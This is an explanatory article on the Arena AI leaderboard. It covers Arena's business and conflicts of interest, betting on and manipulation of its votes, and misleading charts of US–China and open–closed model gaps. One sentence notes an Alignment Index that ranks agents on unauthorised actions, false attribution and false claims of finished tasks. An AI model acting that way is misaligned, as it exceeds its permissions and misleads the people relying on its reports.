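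Some people do have inside knowledge, since a lab's employees could learn of a future leader from a private variant's score before the public did. Kubinec described suspicions of insider betting on a different contract, about the date of an OpenAI release, where a group of bettors made more than $10,000. He doubted that anyone would risk a job at OpenAI for so little. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate the Arena's votes, and bets give them a financial motive to do it. According to Equity, LMArena staff track voting patterns and mouse clicks to look for bots and biased voting.

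### Arena's own business

The ranking has also made its owner valuable. Investors valued the company at $600 million in May 2025, $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion by October 2026. LMArena (2026) named the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm as leaders of the $150 million January round, so the university where the project began is now a part-owner. The other investors it listed were venture funds, not AI labs.

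AI labs pay Arena as customers. In September 2025 the company started selling evaluations, which give labs and other businesses a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users. The Information named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $30 million in December 2025 and had passed $100 million by June 2026. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), the company's chief executive acknowledged that this income was not recurring. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if labs tested less.

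Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, compares Arena to Nielsen in its profile *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Nielsen measures television audiences and sells the results to broadcasters. The comparison also explains the main objection to Arena's business, which is that it has a strong interest in keeping customers who care a lot about where it ranks them. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 publicly ranked ones, and argues that such close ties to the labs create a conflict "of perception" even if the scoring is sound. It doesn't allege that any lab has bought a better rank.

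The company answers that the public leaderboard is free and neutral. Its founders told Equity that labs cannot pay to be listed or removed, and that votes alone determine the scores. Some of the rules support this. Under Arena's policy, nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and the company publishes the score, good or bad. A paying lab therefore cannot hide a bad result for a model it has already released, though it can still withdraw a private variant that does badly.

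Arena also says that anyone can audit the leaderboard, because it has published its code and some of its data. Outsiders can check that the calculation is correct, but they cannot fully recompute the current leaderboard or check which votes Arena excluded, because the company releases only a fraction of the votes.

The main risk is probably that revenue affects Arena's rules. Outright payment for ranks is less likely, since a single proven case would ruin the product. Arena earns more when labs run more battles, according to Sacra's description of its pricing. If labs pay to test private variants, the strict limit that Singh and colleagues wanted would cost Arena money. Even if Arena kept generous testing rules for good scientific reasons, outsiders would have trouble telling those reasons from commercial ones.

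In October 2026 Arena extended its rankings to safety with an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed a task. A low rank could worry a lab's business customers more than losing a few points in the Text Arena. The labs that pay Arena for evaluations therefore have even more at stake in how it designs and scores the index.

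## Arena scores in comparisons of open and closed, American and Chinese models

People also use Arena scores to compare groups of models, such as open-weight and closed, or American and Chinese. The usual chart plots each group's best score over time, and readers take the gap between the two lines as one group's lead.

Each line follows only the group's highest-scoring model at a given time, so a country with one excellent model looks the same as a country with ten, and a single release can open or close the gap overnight. A group with more models is also more likely to have one that scores high by chance, as is a lab that tests many private variants.

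### Stanford's gap charts

The most widely quoted of these charts appear in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 8.04% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025. Over the same period, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.26% to 1.70%.

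The open–closed and US–China charts end with the same two scores, 1385 for a closed American model from Google and 1362 for an open-weight Chinese model from DeepSeek, so one comparison supported both trends. Other tests also supported the US–China finding. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the American lead fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. On MMMU, which tests reasoning about images, it fell less, from 13.5 to 8.1.

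The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), used only the Arena for both comparisons. The table uses the formula for Arena scores to convert the gaps from the two editions into win rates. The 103-point figure comes from Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which redrew the 2025 chart.

| Leader and follower | Date | Edition | Gap as published | Gap in points | Leader's win rate |
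|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, China | January 2024 | 2025 | 9.26% | 103 | 64% |
| US, China | February 2025 | 2025 | 1.70% | 23 | 53% |
| US, China | February 2025 | 2026 | 0.4% | 5 | 51% |
| US, China | March 2026 | 2026 | 2.7% | 39 | 56% |
| Closed, open | May 2023 | 2026 | 15.2% | 174 | 73% |
| Closed, open | August 2024 | 2026 | 0.5% | 7 | 51% |
| Closed, open | February 2025 | 2025 | 1.70% | 23 | 53% |
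| Closed, open | March 2026 | 2026 | 3.4% | 49 | 57% |

The published percentage leads have no meaning because the Arena's scale, like Celsius, has no natural zero. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1464, an American lead of 2.7%. The same votes would have given a lead of 8.4% if the Arena had set its scale 1,000 points lower, or 1.6% if it had set it 1,000 points higher.

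Stanford HAI also wrote that the US–China gap had stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. A single-digit percentage gap can still be large on this scale. A 9% lead over a model with 1464 points would be 132 points, enough to win 68% of battles. The 2025 edition had cited the January 2024 gap of 9.26%, also in single digits, as evidence that American models were well ahead.

The wording of the 2026 findings depends heavily on the starting point. A 39-point gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", while a 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models had "reopened". These gaps correspond to win rates of 56% and 57% for the higher-scoring model. The first description makes sense compared with 2023, and the second compared with August 2024. Since February 2025, however, the US–China gap had grown from 5 points to 39.

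The two editions also give different figures for February 2025. In the earlier one, Google led the American companies and DeepSeek was 23 points behind. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI led with o1 and DeepSeek was 5 points behind. The 2026 edition applied style control to the whole history, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Open-weight models in July 2026

Venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz drew the same kind of chart for open-weight and closed models in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (2026), comparing the two groups to sailboats in a long race. Closed models started far ahead, DeepSeek's R1 brought open models level in early 2025, and they stayed close for nearly a year. Closed models then pulled away with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Tunguz concluded that open models had "never taken an open-water lead" but kept catching up.

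He noted that the scores measure preferences in open-ended chat, not reasoning, coding or work by agents. He described Fable 5 as a "step change", but in early August it scored 1509 on the Text Arena, only 4 points more than the older Claude Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 was a large advance, the improvement barely showed in people's preferences in general chat.

Arena scores may also overstate the quality of some open-weight models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argued that Chinese open-weight labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores than closed American labs do, because fundraising and adoption depend on people believing they are keeping up. He found closed models generally more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. He was writing about benchmarks in general, however, and closed models have their own advantage on the Arena because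 their makers have received more of the battle data.

### How the figures spread

The percentages soon reached readers who don't follow the leaderboard. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a briefing for policymakers, used the 1.70% figure to show that open-weight models were catching up. Scientific American reported the fall from 8% to 1.7% simply as a narrowing "performance gap". The investment firm BOND reprinted the US–China chart in a presentation under a heading about China "catching up", with a note explaining how the votes work.

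The 2026 edition had a similar reception. Fortune (2026) reported that China had "nearly closed its gap" and that in May 2023 GPT-4 had scored more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of battles, so the gap has clearly narrowed since then. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai repeated the 2.7% figure in its summary.

The Next Web (2026) predicted that the finding would "dominate the policy conversation", and compared the 2.7% gap with private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A ratio is meaningful only for the investment figures, but the comparison encourages readers to conclude that 23 times as much money bought a product 2.7% better.

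United Nations University also wrongly reported that six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 25 points of each other. Stanford HAI had counted four companies within that range and then listed the scores of six. DeepSeek's score of 1424 was 79 points below Anthropic's, a gap that predicts a 61% win rate for Anthropic's model against DeepSeek's.

AI News criticized the attention to national competition, arguing that most coverage had skipped the report's more important findings on safety, where the gap between what models can do and how carefully anyone tests them for harm had widened. Yet the first finding it then picked out for more attention was the closing of the US–China gap.

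### From Yi-Lightning to DeepSeek

Chinese companies used the Arena to show their progress before Stanford's charts became popular. In October 2024 the startup 01.AI launched Yi-Lightning, which ranked sixth on the Arena, above the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in May. Based on this ranking, 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) that his company was "only 5 months behind" OpenAI's model.

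01.AI took five months to overtake an old model. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September, and nobody could yet know how long a Chinese company would need to pass it. Lee told TMTPost that he did not expect the delay to shrink, since competitors were training on 100,000 chips and 01.AI on 2,000.

A delay in months is still easier to interpret than a percentage. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured the delay more carefully, using many benchmarks. It calculated the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to do so, and excluded cases where missing test results would probably change the answer. One of these delays, which ended when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached the score, was about ten months. This method also measures only past delays, but it does not depend on a single leaderboard.

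Forecasters also used the Arena to gauge Chinese progress. In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), part of an American policy research organisation, asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three within a year. The final forecast from 88 participants was a 30% chance. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, three days after its release. The Arena still allowed tied ranks, so R1 may have shared third place.

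A few days later DeepSeek was world news. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's product had "quietly" climbed a leaderboard affiliated with Berkeley. In February Bloomberg published another article on how the Arena had announced DeepSeek's arrival before most people had heard of the company. Singh and colleagues later cited that article as an example of the Arena's influence on the media.

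The Arena gave early notice in this case, and DeepSeek had tested prototypes there months earlier. But Bloomberg also mentioned engineers comparing R1's programming with that of American models, and conversations at the World Economic Forum in Davos. When American technology stocks then lost more than a trillion dollars in value, investors were reacting mainly to how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built a strong model, and Arena scores don't measure what a model cost to build.

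### Weekly reports in China

By 2026 Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM were the notable Chinese models on the Text Arena. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, covers them in weekly reports that ifeng.com (凤凰网) carries. Each report identifies the highest-ranked Chinese model on each leaderboard. The tables list the top ten models, followed by the Chinese models ranked lower. In early August they also showed a national flag beside every name.

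The September and November reports include a warning that much other coverage lacks. In 凤凰网's version, the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not measure absolute ability. Scores from different leaderboards should not be compared, and gaps within the margin of error should be treated as ties.

On 3 August, IT Home incorrectly described Kimi K3 as within the margin of error of Claude Opus 5, the leader in web development. The table that ifeng (凤凰网) published lists Kimi K3 at 1676 ±12 and Claude Opus 5 at 1705 ±15. These intervals, 1664 to 1688 and 1690 to 1720, do not overlap, so Claude Opus 5 was very probably ahead.

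The same report announced that the gap between Chinese models and the best foreign ones was continuing to narrow. Its main evidence was Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which had just entered the Text Arena in fifth place with 1496, 13 points behind first. By late November Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th with 1484. It had lost 21 places but only 12 points:

| Week ending | Rank | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | 5 | 1496 ±10 | 3,327 |
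| 6 September 2026 | 22 | 1480 ±6 | 13,346 |
| 22 November 2026 | 26 | 1484 ±4 | 40,248 |

Most of the fall came in the first five weeks, as more votes arrived. The first score was probably a little too high. After those five weeks, the score rose by 4 points while the rank fell another four places.

Qwen 3.8 Max's November score would have placed it about 13th in the August table, so its lower score accounts for roughly eight of the 21 places it lost. Changes among other models account for the rest. The effect of other models is even clearer for Kimi K3, which fell from 12th in early September to 22nd in late November while its score dropped by one point, from 1489 to 1488.

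Ranks can even move in the opposite direction to the gap. The figures below come from the same three weekly reports:

| Week ending | Leaderboard | Best Chinese model | Rank | Points behind first | Leader's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Text | Qwen 3.8 Max | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 6 September | Text | Kimi K3 | 12 | 18 | 53% |
| 22 November | Text | Kimi K3 | 22 | 39 | 56% |
| 2 August | Web development | Kimi K3 | 2 | 29 | 54% |
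| 6 September | Web development | Qwen 3.8 Max (0902) | 4 | 111 | 65% |
| 22 November | Web development | Qwen4 Max | 9 | 73 | 60% |

Between September and November, the best Chinese model in web development fell from fourth to ninth, even though the gap to first place shrank by 38 points. In November, the best Chinese model in text ranked only 22nd, but it was fewer points behind first place than the best Chinese model in web development, because the text leaderboard had more models within a small range of scores.

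The web development gap also widened from 29 points on 3 August to 111 on 7 September, largely because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Someone writing about national progress would have reached very different conclusions on those two dates, even though the best Chinese score rose by 10 points in between.

### What a high rank says about the frontier

A high Text Arena rank is weak evidence that a company has one of the most capable models. In late November 2026, 凤凰网 reported Text Arena scores of 1511 ±6 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 1503 ±9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The intervals overlap, and an 8-point lead means winning about 51% of battles, so voters liked the two models about equally. But Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 and Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index.

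Different settings could explain part of this. Both sites tested Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting. The Arena also ran Muse Wonder at "Max", but Artificial Analysis may have used a lower reasoning setting for it. Artificial Analysis also tested the standard model rather than the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Even so, 21 points is a large difference on an index where the best model scores 65.

The choice of measure also changes the order of American and Chinese models. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, 3 points above Muse Wonder. On the Text Arena, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 29 points below Muse Wonder and ranked 29th.

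Rankings on the Intelligence Index also depend on which tests it includes. Artificial Analysis revised the index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private test questions. A Kimi model had ranked fourth under the previous version, but after the revision the best Chinese model ranked 12th, 18 points behind Fable 5.2. 祁 thought the change was reasonable, because completing difficult work now matters more than answering questions, and read the result as a sign that American labs were pulling ahead again. But the new tests caused at least part of the drop, so the drop doesn't show how much the gap had grown since the summer.

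Ordinary users' preferences are a reasonable measure of competition in their own right, because companies compete for people who use chatbots to write emails, plan trips and understand their homework, and those people choose the answers they like. A model that does better on graduate physics but annoys its users may lose them. Blind votes measure these preferences more directly than exams do. Winning 44% of battles against the leader is strong evidence that Chinese labs can make a chatbot that people like about as much as the best American one.

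*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes a harsher view, arguing that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. It bases this on the findings of Singh and colleagues about private testing and unequal data. Those findings show that labs can adapt to the Arena, but they do not directly show that persuasion drives the votes. The effects of length and cheerful tone are better evidence for that. The criticism matters most when people use the Text Arena to judge which country leads in AI for science, cyber defence or the automation of work.

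Commercial competition also depends on price. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the text processed by models he could classify as open or closed. He cautioned that OpenRouter is only part of the market. Developers pay for every request on OpenRouter, so a model that wins 44% of battles may be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. But Chinese models are not always cheaper. In the November tables from 凤凰网, Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, while Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15.
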